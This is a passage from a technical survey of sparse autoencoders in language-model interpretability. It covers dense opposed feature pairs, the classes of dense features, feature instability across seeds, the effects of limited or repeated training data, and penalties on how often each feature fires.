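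### Why dense features come in opposed pairs

The opposed pairs that Gao and colleagues noticed turned out to be common. To measure them, Sun and colleagues defined an antipodality score for each feature i:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \Big( \mathrm{sim}\big(w_i, w_j\big) \cdot \mathrm{sim}\big(d_i, d_j\big) \Big),$$

where w is a feature's encoder row, d is its decoder direction, and sim is the cosine similarity. If two features have encoder rows with a similarity of −0.95 and decoder directions with a similarity of −0.97, the product is 0.92. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, because two positive similarities give a positive product. The researchers checked for this and found that scores came close to 1 only when both similarities were near −1.

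Most dense features, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The trend held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and at several layers.

The workshop abstract also reports that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token. This conflicts with the conjecture that one member cancels the other's mistakes, which would require both to be active at once. The observations come from different SAEs, so the conjecture may still hold for some of the GPT-2 pairs, but it can't be the general explanation.

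Dorrell offers one that involves no failure at all. Suppose the activations contain a signal x that varies along a single line, and the SAE uses an L1 penalty. Feature values can't be negative, so a feature can only push the reconstruction in one direction from the bias b. A pair of opposed features can cover both sides:

$$f_{+} = \max(0,\, x - b), \qquad f_{-} = \max(0,\, b - x).$$

When λ is very small, the SAE reconstructs the signal almost perfectly, so the best bias b is the one that minimises the penalty. The penalty is λ times the average of |x − b|, which is smallest when b is the median of x.

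If a signal is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five tokens, a single feature has to start from a bias of 0, and its values add up to 10. With the bias at the median, 2, a pair of features can represent the same signal. The positive feature takes the values 1 and 2 and the negative feature takes 2 and 1, for a total of 6. Each fires on two of the five tokens, so both are dense.

If the signal is instead 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4, the median is 0 and no value lies below it, so one feature is enough. In general, a signal that is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens gets one feature, and a denser signal gets two. Neither feature in a pair can fire on more than half of the tokens, which fits the observed range of 10% to 50%. Dorrell proves that for a signal along one line, no solution with more than two features has a lower loss, even if a separate cluster of very high values seems to need its own feature.

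On this account, both positions are partly right. The dense signal is in the activations, but the SAE splits it into two features because it doesn't allow negative values. This may also explain why the rarer features in GPT-2 Small looked uninterpretable. Some scales have a word for each end, such as early and late in a text. But the opposite of "repetitive" or "first token" is just everything else, and a reader who looks at examples of that will see no pattern.

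The proof covers the L1 penalty, but Sun and colleagues measured pairs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features. Such a limit can also favour a pair if most values lie near the middle. For example, with values of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4 and a bias of 2, a pair reconstructs all five values exactly by firing on only two tokens, while a single feature needs to fire on four.

If the ban on negative values splits the signal, lifting it should remove the pairs. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the k values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, so one feature can represent two opposite concepts. Dorrell, citing Sun and colleagues, writes that the dense pairs disappear with this activation function. However, merging a pair doesn't make the signal sparser. Two features that each fire on 40% of tokens, but never on the same token, become one feature that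 fires on 80%.

### What the dense features respond to

If dense features track real signals, it should be possible to name some of them. Sun and colleagues tried this on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, using those with about 16,000 features on each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense features into six classes using automatic tests:

| Class | Test for membership | Where it occurs |
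|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation above 0.4 (or below −0.4) with the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | sentence and paragraph before layer 10; text throughout |
| Context-binding | over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way | middle layers |
| Entropy ("nullspace") | over 20% of the encoder row's length lies in directions with little direct effect on predictions | late layers |
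| First letter ("alphabet") | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses start with the same character | dense only in the last layer |
| Meaningful word | content words predict its firing with an AUC above 0.75 | early layers |
| Principal component | cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | many layers |

(AUC is a score for how well a yes/no property predicts an outcome, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

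**Position.** For each dense feature, the researchers projected the activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto its decoder direction and correlated the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. Some features had clearly stronger correlations than the rest. In one example, adding extra newlines for formatting did not affect a feature that tracked paragraphs, which suggests that it follows real paragraph breaks. Predicting each token plausibly requires this information, because the chance that a sentence is about to end depends on its length so far. The test is limited because it uses the projection onto the feature's direction rather than the feature's own values. It shows that the direction carries position, but the feature might fire on only part of the range.

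**Entropy.** A language model's unembedding matrix converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Some directions in the activation hardly affect these scores, yet the activation can be large along them. In the SAE at layer 25, only 0.4% of features had more than a fifth of their encoder row's length in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of these features were dense, and those dense features made up 40% of all dense features in the layer.

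A direction that doesn't directly affect the scores can still control how confident the model is, because RMSNorm divides the activation by a measure of its overall size before the unembedding. Suppose the activation has a useful part of size 3 and a perpendicular part of size 4 that doesn't directly affect the scores. The activation's length is 5, so dividing by the length shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, it would be 1. If the scores of the two most likely tokens differ by three times the useful part, the leading token has a probability of 86% with the perpendicular part and 95% without it. A larger perpendicular part makes the model spread its probabilities more evenly, which raises the entropy.

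Sun and colleagues tested this by fixing the activation at a constant value along a feature's direction and measuring the change in entropy. Some of these features had a much larger effect than 50 random features, and removing the information from one opposed pair lowered the entropy. When they froze the RMSNorm scaling, the effect became much smaller, as the explanation predicts. This is the study's best evidence that a dense feature has a function in the model, because it comes from an intervention. But other features in the class had almost no effect on entropy, so being in the class doesn't show that a feature affects entropy.

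At layer 25, the researchers found 114 features that raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. One fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose scores it changed most began with R. Only 21 of the 114 were dense, but they made up 20% of the layer's dense features. The rest included narrower features, such as one for words beginning with "br" that fired on 0.6% of tokens.

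This test measures only how a feature affects the output, not when it fires. The feature for U fired on 11% of tokens, but few English words start with U, so it must be active mostly before words with other initials. Perhaps it makes U slightly more or less likely in many places. A label like "the next word starts with U" would describe the feature's effect well but would be a poor guide to when it fires.

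**Context-binding features** fire on long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to another. For example, an opposed pair of features at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test whether the pair affects what the model writes, the researchers pushed the activation towards one member while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which member's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For several pairs, the continuation usually changed in the expected direction. For the layer-12 pair, the judge found 4.3% of cases unclear when it saw passages from the same text, and 71.1% when it saw passages from other texts. Some of this difference is expected, since a continuation usually resembles its own text more than an unrelated one. If the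 researchers' reading is right, these features track real information but are not monosemantic, because each seems to represent whichever topic is current.

The remaining two classes have looser labels. The meaningful-word features respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and for many of them the prediction has an AUC of only about 0.8. The last class is an opposed pair that reconstructs most of the first principal component. The pair persisted when the SAE's size or L0 changed, but nobody has found a simple meaning for it. Most other dense features were largely unrelated to the top components, so SAEs copying the main directions does not explain the link between density and variance.

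Over half of the dense features fit none of the classes. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would make them artefacts. They also attribute short-lived rises in the number of features just above 5% and 10% in the first few layers to variation in SAE training. They chose the cutoffs in the table for illustration, and some features passed more than one test.

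### A stable subspace with unstable features

The removal experiment shows that dense features depend on a particular subspace. Many different sets of features can span that subspace, so the experiment doesn't show that each feature in it has its own meaning.

Suppose a model uses two perpendicular directions to store whether each token is late (+1) or early (−1) in the text, and whether the text is formal (+1) or informal (−1). An SAE could learn a pair of opposite features for each direction. Two features would then be active on every token, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. It could instead learn four features that point diagonally between the two directions, one for each combination, such as "late and formal". Only one feature would then be active on each token, with a value of √2, or about 1.41.

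The diagonal features reconstruct the activations equally well and have lower L1 and L0. If the two facts are independent, each diagonal feature fires on a quarter of tokens, so it is still dense, but none matches either of the two facts the model stores. Removing the subspace would eliminate the dense features whether or not they matched the stored facts. Dorrell shows more generally that, with enough features, an SAE with an L1 penalty has the lowest loss when every distinct direction from the bias has its own feature. Researchers usually trust sparsity to find the right features because they assume the underlying concepts rarely occur together, and this assumption fails for dense signals.

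When signals vary continuously, several sets of features may have nearly the same loss, and which one training finds can depend on the random starting weights. Consistent with this, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but not the same dense features within it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense features may span the model's true dense directions without lining up with them. They suggest this as one reason why features that track sentences are hard to tell apart from those that track paragraphs.

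Many SAE features change with the seed, not just dense ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the features that change concentrate in subspaces that stay the same across seeds. In an artificial example with known features, SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features. In the paper's real models, the unstable features were mostly rare, so the paper supports the general mechanism but doesn't test it on dense features.

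Allowing negative values removes some of this freedom, because the SAE no longer has to build each line from two halves. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared AbsTopK with TopK on two real models. The AbsTopK SAEs learned more similar features from one training run to the next, but their reconstruction error was higher, contrary to the results of the original AbsTopK study. The similarity measure covers all features together, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the dense ones. Negative values also don't solve the problem of the diagonals. In the example above, a pair of diagonal features that can take either sign still uses only one active feature per token, while the pair that matches the model's facts uses two.

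## What small and repeated training sets do to features

Dense features occur in SAEs trained on billions of tokens, so a shortage of data can't be their only cause. A shortage might still make them more common, depending partly on the kind of shortage.

### Four ways for data to be limited

| Condition | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Few distinct tokens | 10 million tokens, each from a different document, used once | fewer examples of each concept, and fewer training steps |
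| Many tokens from few documents | 10 million tokens from 1,000 long documents | the examples resemble one another |
| Several epochs | 10 million tokens used 800 times | more training steps, but no new examples |
| A narrow subject | 8 billion tokens of court rulings | how common each concept is |

These conditions often occur together. A hospital that trains an SAE for 50 epochs on a few thousand clinical notes has all four. If many of the SAE's features turn out dense, the hospital can't tell from that run alone which condition is responsible.

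### The sampling arithmetic

If a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens and the training set has N tokens drawn independently, the expected number of occurrences is pN. The chance that the concept never occurs is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN).

| The concept occurs on one token in | Expected in 10 million tokens | Chance of none in 10 million | Expected in 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
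| 100,000 | 100 | almost zero | 80,000 |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | 8,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 37% | 800 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 90% | 80 |

Training for 800 epochs on the 10 million tokens processes 8 billion activations, as many as Anthropic's 2023 run, and makes the same number of updates if the batch size is the same. A concept found on one token in a million contributes to the gradient about 8,000 times, but these contributions come from the same ten tokens, each repeated 800 times. Repeating the data adds no examples of concepts that are missing from the sample.

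Ten examples may be enough to detect a concept but not to find its direction accurately. Suppose each activation that contains the concept is the sum of the concept's own vector and everything else on that token, and that everything else is r times as long. If everything else varies independently from one occurrence to the next, the average of m distinct occurrences has a cosine similarity with the true direction of roughly

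$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/m}} .$$

With r = 3, one occurrence gives a similarity of 0.32, ten give 0.73, a hundred give 0.96, and 8,000 give more than 0.999. Repeating the same ten occurrences leaves it at 0.73, because every pass contains the same accidental content. A trained SAE can do better than a plain average, since its other features may account for part of the remaining content.

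Taking a small sample's tokens from few documents makes it less representative, because many concepts occur in bursts. If a concept has an average rate of one token in a million but always appears 50 times in the same document, 10 million tokens of whole documents contain 0.2 bursts on average. The sample then has an 82% chance of missing the concept, compared with 0.005% if every token comes from a different document. If the sample does include a burst, its 50 tokens share a subject and a style, so averaging over them doesn't remove this shared content from the concept's estimated direction.

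The number of concepts an SAE can learn well may therefore grow with the number of distinct tokens. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that concepts learned from human-written text approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common concept is 1/n as common as the most common one. If the most common concept occurs on 10% of tokens and learning a concept well takes 1,000 occurrences, 10 million tokens are enough for about 1,000 concepts and 8 billion are enough for about 800,000. The 10% and 1,000 figures are rough assumptions. Bricken and colleagues similarly hypothesised that rare features are harder to find because they appear less often in the training data, so they used a large dataset. As they gave their SAEs more features, they kept finding rarer ones. They expected that an SAE for a large model might need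 a substantial fraction of that model's training corpus.

On these numbers, an SAE with 16,384 features trained on 10 million tokens would have about 15,000 more features than well-sampled concepts. The dispute about density is largely about what these extra features do.

### What happens when researchers reduce the data

A few million activations are enough to find some interpretable features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) trained autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three epochs. Even 50 million is less than 1% of the number Anthropic used that year.

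*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares training runs of different lengths. For ordinary SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations, 50,000 training samples were clearly too few. Between 200,000 and 800,000 samples, the number of live features and L0 changed little for a given degradation in the language model's predictions. For SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, the number of live features kept improving with more samples, so the amount of data needed depends on the training objective.

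The weather-model study described earlier needed far more. The researchers collected 2.39 billion activation vectors from forty years of weather and did not reuse any of them. The validation error took at least 20 years of data, or about 1.2 billion vectors, to level off. The amount of data each SAE needed before 90% of its features were live roughly followed a power law, with a different offset for each dictionary size. However, each additional year of data also meant more updates. At their batch size, 20 years of data gives about 146,000 updates, and the same number of updates on less data might have revived as many features. Many of the vectors also came from neighbouring places or from times six hours apart, so the 1.2 billion vectors probably contain much less variety than the same number of independent samples would.

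The most detailed comparison is by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of web text. Reconstruction needed little data. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B recovered 97.9% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 98.7% after 500 million.

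The features themselves changed much more. The researchers paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. Only 2% of the BatchTopK features learned from 5 million tokens had such a match in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both SAEs, so the SAEs apparently started from the same initial weights, and different random seeds are unlikely to explain the low match.

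It is less clear whether the cause was fewer distinct tokens or fewer updates. The paper describes a fixed number of training steps but also a single use of each selected activation. These can't both be true with a constant batch size of 2,048, since 5 million activations fill only about 2,440 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. The L1 penalty was meant to rise to full strength over 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,440 steps would have ended at about half strength. In the full-data runs on Gemma, halving the strongest penalty more than tripled L0, from 84 to 271. The 5-million-token run ended with an L0 of 83, so the penalty evidently reached full strength. Either the researchers shortened the warm-up, or the run had more steps than a single use of the data allows.

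If scarce data made features denser, so that they fired on more tokens overall, L0 should rise at a fixed L1 penalty as the dataset shrinks. The table shows L0 at the strongest penalty for each model and dictionary size.

| L1 SAE | L0 with 5 million tokens | L0 with 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 features | 83 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 features | 101 | 107 |
| Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | 179 | 163 |
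| Pythia-160M, 65,536 features | 449 | 408 |
| Qwen3-8B, 65,536 features | 97 | 112 |

L0 is not consistently higher with the small dataset. At one of the weaker penalties on Qwen3-8B, it was 36% lower with the small dataset than with the large one (502 versus 788). These results don't rule out an increase in dense features, because L0 could stay the same if thousands of other features fired slightly less often.

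One result suggests that small training sets make features denser, but it may have more to do with the fixed threshold that BatchTopK SAEs use after training than with the features they learn. The larger BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia had a training target of 80 active features per token. In evaluation, the one trained on 5 million tokens had 352 and the one trained on 500 million had 268. The second figure is also far above the target, so most of the excess isn't due to scarce data. JumpReLU SAEs of the same size on the same model showed the opposite trend, with 297 active features per token after 5 million tokens and 322 after 500 million.

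The share of dead features can also vary widely when the amount of data stays the same. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports on SAEs trained on 50 million tokens from one layer of Qwen3-8B. In a standard SAE with about 16,000 features, 77% were dead, and tripling the dictionary raised this to 89%. Only 28% were dead in an SAE of the smaller size that scored features by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. The amount of data alone therefore does not explain the standard SAE's high share of dead features.

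### Repeating the data

Bricken and colleagues advised against repeating data but published no ablation. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this directly in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They fixed the total number of activations processed and varied how many were distinct. Each SAE trained repeatedly on a stored buffer of activations until it reached the fixed total.

Quality improved rapidly as the buffer grew, then plateaued. Beyond that point, replaying the buffer was nearly as effective as using fresh activations throughout, and the buffer didn't have to grow with the training budget. The researchers checked the pattern on several layers of Llama-3.1, on Qwen3 models of different sizes, and with BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. In their experiments, replay reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality. For a budget of 1 billion activations,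 that would mean a buffer of about 16 to 125 million, with each activation used 8 to 64 times.

These results don't support a general rule against repetition, but the 2023 advice could still hold in two cases. The first is below the plateau, where the shortage of distinct activations reduces quality and more passes don't make up for it. The second is the rarest features, which the measures may miss. If an SAE failed to learn 1,000 concepts that each occur on one token in a million, this would affect at most 0.1% of tokens, too few to change the average reconstruction error noticeably. Automated interpretability scores only the features that an SAE has learned, so it wouldn't detect the missing ones either.

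The study's abstract lists explained variance, reconstruction error, feature absorption, automated interpretability and sparse probing as its measures, but not dead features or firing rates. No published experiment appears to vary the number of distinct tokens at a fixed number of updates and report how often individual features fire.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), from which TopK SAEs descend, describes how repeated passes over the training data might concentrate activity in a few features. In training on images of handwritten digits, when only 15 hidden units could be active at a time, the first few epochs greedily assigned units to groups of images, much as a clustering algorithm would. Later epochs kept selecting and reinforcing those units, while the others received no gradient and stayed dead. If this left 100 usable units, each would have to fire on 15% of images on average. The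 remedy was to set the limit on active units at 100 and lower it to 15 over the first half of training.

This effect comes from a tight sparsity limit early in training. It doesn't require the same images in each epoch, since fresh images of the same ten digits would reinforce the same units. Repetition would matter only if it made the early groupings harder to undo, which the paper doesn't test.

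Training for many epochs doesn't always lead to dead features either. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes TopK SAEs trained for several epochs on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole abstract. Only the SAEs with k = 16 developed dead features, and those features had all recovered by the end of training. A feature counted as dead if it hadn't fired in the last epoch, so one that fired on a single abstract would have counted as live.

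An SAE can also reconstruct new data well after many passes over its training set. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features for 100 epochs on activations from aircraft images. The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance on a test set, so it hadn't simply memorised its training images. But an SAE can score that high by using many features at once, which makes the score poor evidence about how often each feature fires.

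### Memorised examples

A feature memorises an example if it fires on that example and nothing else. This is geometrically easy. Suppose 10 million activations pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions. A feature aligned with one of them would have a cosine similarity of 1 with that activation and about 0.23 with the closest of the others, so a wide range of thresholds would separate the two. Real activations are less evenly spread, and a feature for one token will often also fire on similar tokens elsewhere.

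Memorisation hardly reduces the average loss when examples far outnumber features. With one feature per example, an SAE with 16,384 features can memorise at most 0.16% of 10 million tokens. The risk of memorisation grows as the number of examples falls towards the number of features.

*Successor Heads* (2023) comes close to that point. To find features that track the last digit of a number, the researchers trained an SAE on the numbers from 0 to 500, each with and without a leading space, and a few other words such as days and months. The numbers alone give about 1,000 tokens. The researchers used 90% of the tokens for training and the rest for validation. The SAE had 512 features and trained for 100 epochs, so it could have learned a separate feature for more than half of the number tokens in its training set. The researchers separately tested whether the number features carried over to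 the other words.

Memorising one example lowers the average loss more when the training set is small. Suppose the SAE leaves an error of length 3 on an example, and λ = 1. The best activation for a feature that points along the error is 2.5, which lowers the loss on that example from 9 to 2.75. This reduces the average loss by about 0.007 over 900 examples, but by only about 0.0000006 over 10 million. If the SAE sees each example once, the feature also gets only one update from it. Training for many epochs on a small set therefore creates the best conditions for memorisation.

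By definition, a memorised feature fires on a single training example, which is about 0.1% of a set of 900 and 0.00001% of a set of 10 million. It could pass the 10% threshold for a dense feature only if the training set had fewer than ten examples.

Held-out text would reveal such features, but it takes a lot of text to distinguish them from valid features that rarely fire. A valid feature that fires on one token in a million on average has a 37% chance of not firing in a million held-out tokens, and a 5% chance of not firing in 3 million.

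Anthropic chose SAEs partly to avoid overfitting. Bricken and colleagues write that standard dictionary learning methods had significant problems with overfitting, and they describe the SAE as a comparatively weak method. Its encoder makes one linear pass followed by a ReLU, whereas many standard methods search for the best combination of features for every input. The weaker encoder gives some protection against overfitting, but their experiment used 8 billion unrepeated activations, so it doesn't test how well that protection works on a few thousand examples.

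### How a narrow corpus raises firing rates

A narrow corpus can make a valid feature dense even when training works correctly. Suppose a feature for legal writing fires on 90% of tokens in legal text and 0.1% of other tokens. If legal text makes up a share s of the corpus's tokens, the feature's overall firing rate is 0.9s + 0.001(1 − s).

| Share of legal text | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
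| 11% | about 10% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 90% |

As with the Arabic feature, only the corpus changes. The legal feature counts as dense once legal text exceeds about 11% of it.

*Successor Heads* provides a smaller example, with the numbers from 0 to 500. Of these 501 numbers, 51 end in 0 and 50 end in each of the other digits. Among the numbers alone, a perfect feature for "ends in 0" would count as dense because it would fire on 10.2% of them, but one for "ends in 7" would fire on 9.98% and would not count as dense.

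Training on the narrow corpus can also change which features the SAE learns. If the legal direction is present at strength 1 on 90% of tokens, an ordinary feature for it adds 0.9λ to the average L1 penalty. The SAE can instead put the legal direction in its decoder bias and learn an opposite feature that fires on the other 10%, which adds only 0.1λ. A researcher looking for a "legal" feature would then find one that fires on boilerplate or page numbers instead. Distinctions that are rare on the web, such as criminal versus civil cases, could become dense because they divide the whole corpus.

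A narrow corpus also has an advantage, which is that concepts specific to its domain occur more often per token. This is the main reason for training domain-specific SAEs. If a legal concept occurs on one web token in a million, only in legal text, and legal text is 1% of the web, the concept occurs on one legal token in 10,000. Ten million legal tokens would then contain about 1,000 occurrences, compared with about ten in the same number of general web tokens.

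Training on an unrepresentative set of activations can make features fire less, even when the source text is broad. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma-2-2B, the 5 million activations this method selected had norms 29% larger on average than those in the full stream. A BatchTopK SAE trained on them used 51 features per token in evaluation, compared with 80 for an SAE trained on a random sample. Activations with larger norms produce larger pre-activations, so the SAE probably learned a threshold that features cleared less often on ordinary tokens.

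A fair comparison of firing rates therefore needs one common corpus, preferably a broad one, for all the SAEs.

### The argument that scarce data make features dense

The argument is that a small dataset lacks many rare concepts, so some features have nothing specific to learn. Learning common directions reduces error the most, and a penalty on average activity still allows a few features to fire constantly. The leftover features therefore learn the common directions and become dense.

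The sampling arithmetic supports the claim about rare concepts, and Ghosh and colleagues' results on feature absorption are consistent with it. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. A feature for words beginning with S, for instance, might not fire on "snake" if the SAE also has a snake feature. In the L1 SAEs with 65,536 features and the strongest penalty, the absorption score rose from 0.41 with 5 million tokens to 0.52 with 500 million on Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.48 to 0.71 on Pythia-160M. An SAE trained on less data may lack the snake feature, so the general feature still fires on "snake" as it should.

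That is a plausible way for scarce data to raise some firing rates. But it makes the general features more accurate, and these scores provide no evidence that those features fire more than 10% of the time. Fewer training updates could have the same effect, and the trend was inconsistent in the other types of SAE.

Sparse autoencoders have more incentive to learn common directions than rare ones, whatever the size of the dataset. A feature that fires on a share p of tokens and removes a squared error of g² each time lowers the average error by pg². With g = 2, the reduction is 0.8 for a direction present on 20% of tokens and 0.000004 for one present on a token in a million. The formula doesn't depend on dataset size, so the incentive to learn common directions is as strong with 8 billion tokens as with 10 million. Autoencoders also learn common directions sooner, so a short run could learn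 little else. That would be an effect of too few updates, and repeating the data could fix it.

How much average penalties tolerate frequent features doesn't depend on the size of the dataset either. The argument still needs a reason why surplus features would become dense instead of dying, memorising examples or splitting existing concepts more finely, and an L1 penalty doesn't provide one. If one feature already represents a common direction, a second feature that fires on it doesn't lower the loss, and any noise it adds raises the loss.

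TopK gives a reason to expect dense features when data is scarce, because fewer usable features would have to fill the same k places, just as when features die. If scarce data left only 1,000 usable features and k were 64, those features would fire on average 6.4% of the time, and many could pass 10%. If this explanation is right, dense features should appear together with dead ones, and more in TopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs. On Qwen3-8B, the L1 SAEs trained on less data had lower L0, which is consistent with this explanation because an L1 SAE can leave surplus features inactive. But no published count of dense features tests the prediction.

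The dense features that Sun and colleagues studied came from SAEs trained on a billion tokens, so scarce data aren't necessary for dense features to form. Memorisation, the best-understood effect of repeating a small dataset, produces rare features instead. Scarce data may still add dense features to those that always appear, but two other factors could also explain the additional ones. Small datasets are usually narrow, and a narrow corpus raises firing rates by itself. A large constant offset in the activations does too.

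Koriagin and colleagues' design could separate these explanations with little extra work. Their SAEs had the same training budget but were trained on different numbers of distinct activations, and some of the experiments used only mathematical text or Python code. Measuring every feature's firing rate on one broad held-out corpus would show whether dense features become more common as the number of distinct activations falls. If they do, even with broad training text and mean-centred activations, that would be the first direct support for the scarce-data argument.

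## Penalties on how often each feature fires

One way to prevent dense features is to add a training penalty on how often each feature fires. Limits on L0 don't do this, because the average L0 stays the same when activity moves from one feature to another. A penalty on each feature's firing rate can remove most dense features, but the SAE may then spread the same signals over more features that are no easier to understand.

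### Why a limit on L0 ignores the spread of rates

Take a batch of B inputs and an SAE with n features, and write pᵢ for the firing rate of feature i in that batch. The average L0 is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x_b)>0\big] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x_b)>0\big]\right) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \;=\; n\,\bar p .$$

The average L0 can be calculated by counting firings feature by feature instead of input by input. Dividing each feature's count by the number of inputs gives its firing rate, so the average L0 equals the number of features times their mean firing rate. An L0 penalty therefore depends on the rates only through that mean.

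Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features and an average L0 of 20. Each feature could fire on 2% of inputs. Alternatively, 20 features could each fire on 50% of inputs and the other 980 on about 1.02%, with each group adding 10 to L0. The L0 penalty is the same in both cases, even though the second SAE has 20 dense features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this argument in Google DeepMind research notes from 2025 to explain the dense features in JumpReLU SAEs. They argue that an L0 penalty isn't enough to stop a dense feature from forming if the feature reduces the reconstruction error. They say the argument also applies to TopK, where k fixes the mean firing rate but not how rates vary across features.

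### One target rate for every unit

An older penalty for sparse autoencoders does act on each hidden unit separately. It sets a target ρ for the unit's average activation and penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \hat\rho_i) = \rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i}.$$

Here ρ̂ᵢ is the unit's average activation over the data. With a target of 0.05, the penalty is zero when the average equals the target, about 0.094 at 0.2 and about 0.148 at 0.001. It therefore pushes rare units up as well as frequent ones down. The push is much stronger on rare units, since the slope of the penalty is about −49 at an average of 0.001 and about 0.94 at 0.2.

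The penalty was designed for sigmoid units, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and it uses a unit's mean activation instead of the share of inputs on which it fires. A unit with a value of 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05, and so does a unit with a value of 0.05 on every input. With a target of 0.05, neither unit is penalized, even though the second fires on every input. The formula is undefined for ReLU features whose mean activation exceeds 1.

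Replacing the mean activation with a firing rate would fix this mismatch, but any feature that happened not to fire in a batch would have an estimated rate of zero and an infinite penalty. A single target rate is also a poor fit for language, where some concepts are thousands of times as common as others. An SAE with 16,384 features that all fired on 5% of tokens would have an L0 of 819.

A penalty can avoid setting a single target rate for every feature by penalizing only rates that are too low or only rates that are too high. For example, max(0, ln p_min − ln pᵢ) is zero for every feature that fires more often than a chosen floor p_min, and grows as a feature's rate falls further below it. This term discourages dead features but has no effect on dense ones.

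### A penalty that grows with the square of the rate

Smith and colleagues did the reverse and raised the cost at the high end. Their quadratic-frequency penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

The first part, Σpᵢ, is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part sums the squared rates, and the constant p₀ is the firing rate at which a feature's squared term equals its linear term. The researchers tried p₀ values of 0.1 and 0.01 to suppress features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

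The sum of the squared rates depends on their mean and variance, since Σpᵢ² = n(p̄² + Var(p)). Fixing L0 also fixes the mean rate p̄, so the sum can fall only if the rates become more equal. The table compares the penalties, without λ, on the two SAEs with 1,000 features.

| Penalty | All at 2% | 20 at 50%, 980 at 1.02% |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 20 | 20 |
| KL on firing rates, target 2% | 0 | about 15.5 |
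| Squared rates only | 0.4 | about 5.1 |
| Quadratic, p₀ = 0.1 | 24 | about 71 |
| Quadratic, p₀ = 0.01 | 60 | about 530 |

Penalising only the squared rates avoids having to choose p₀, but Smith and colleagues reject this version because it penalises rare features too little. Its slope is 2pᵢ, so a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 could fire more often with almost no added penalty. They write that the resulting distribution has neither very frequent nor very rare features. Rare features are often the most specific ones, so losing them would be a serious drawback, even if the dense ones were removed too. The linear part of the quadratic penalty prevents this by penalising every feature at least as much as the normal L0 penalty does.

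That price is the slope of the penalty, 1 + 2pᵢ/p₀, in multiples of the L0 coefficient λ:

| Firing rate | Price with p₀ = 0.1 | Price with p₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0002 | 1.002 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 10% | 3 | 21 |
| 50% | 11 | 101 |

The gradient is the L0 gradient that JumpReLU training already estimates, multiplied by the factor in the table. It still reaches only the thresholds, so the penalty can make a frequent feature fire less often by raising its threshold, but it does not directly change the direction the feature detects.

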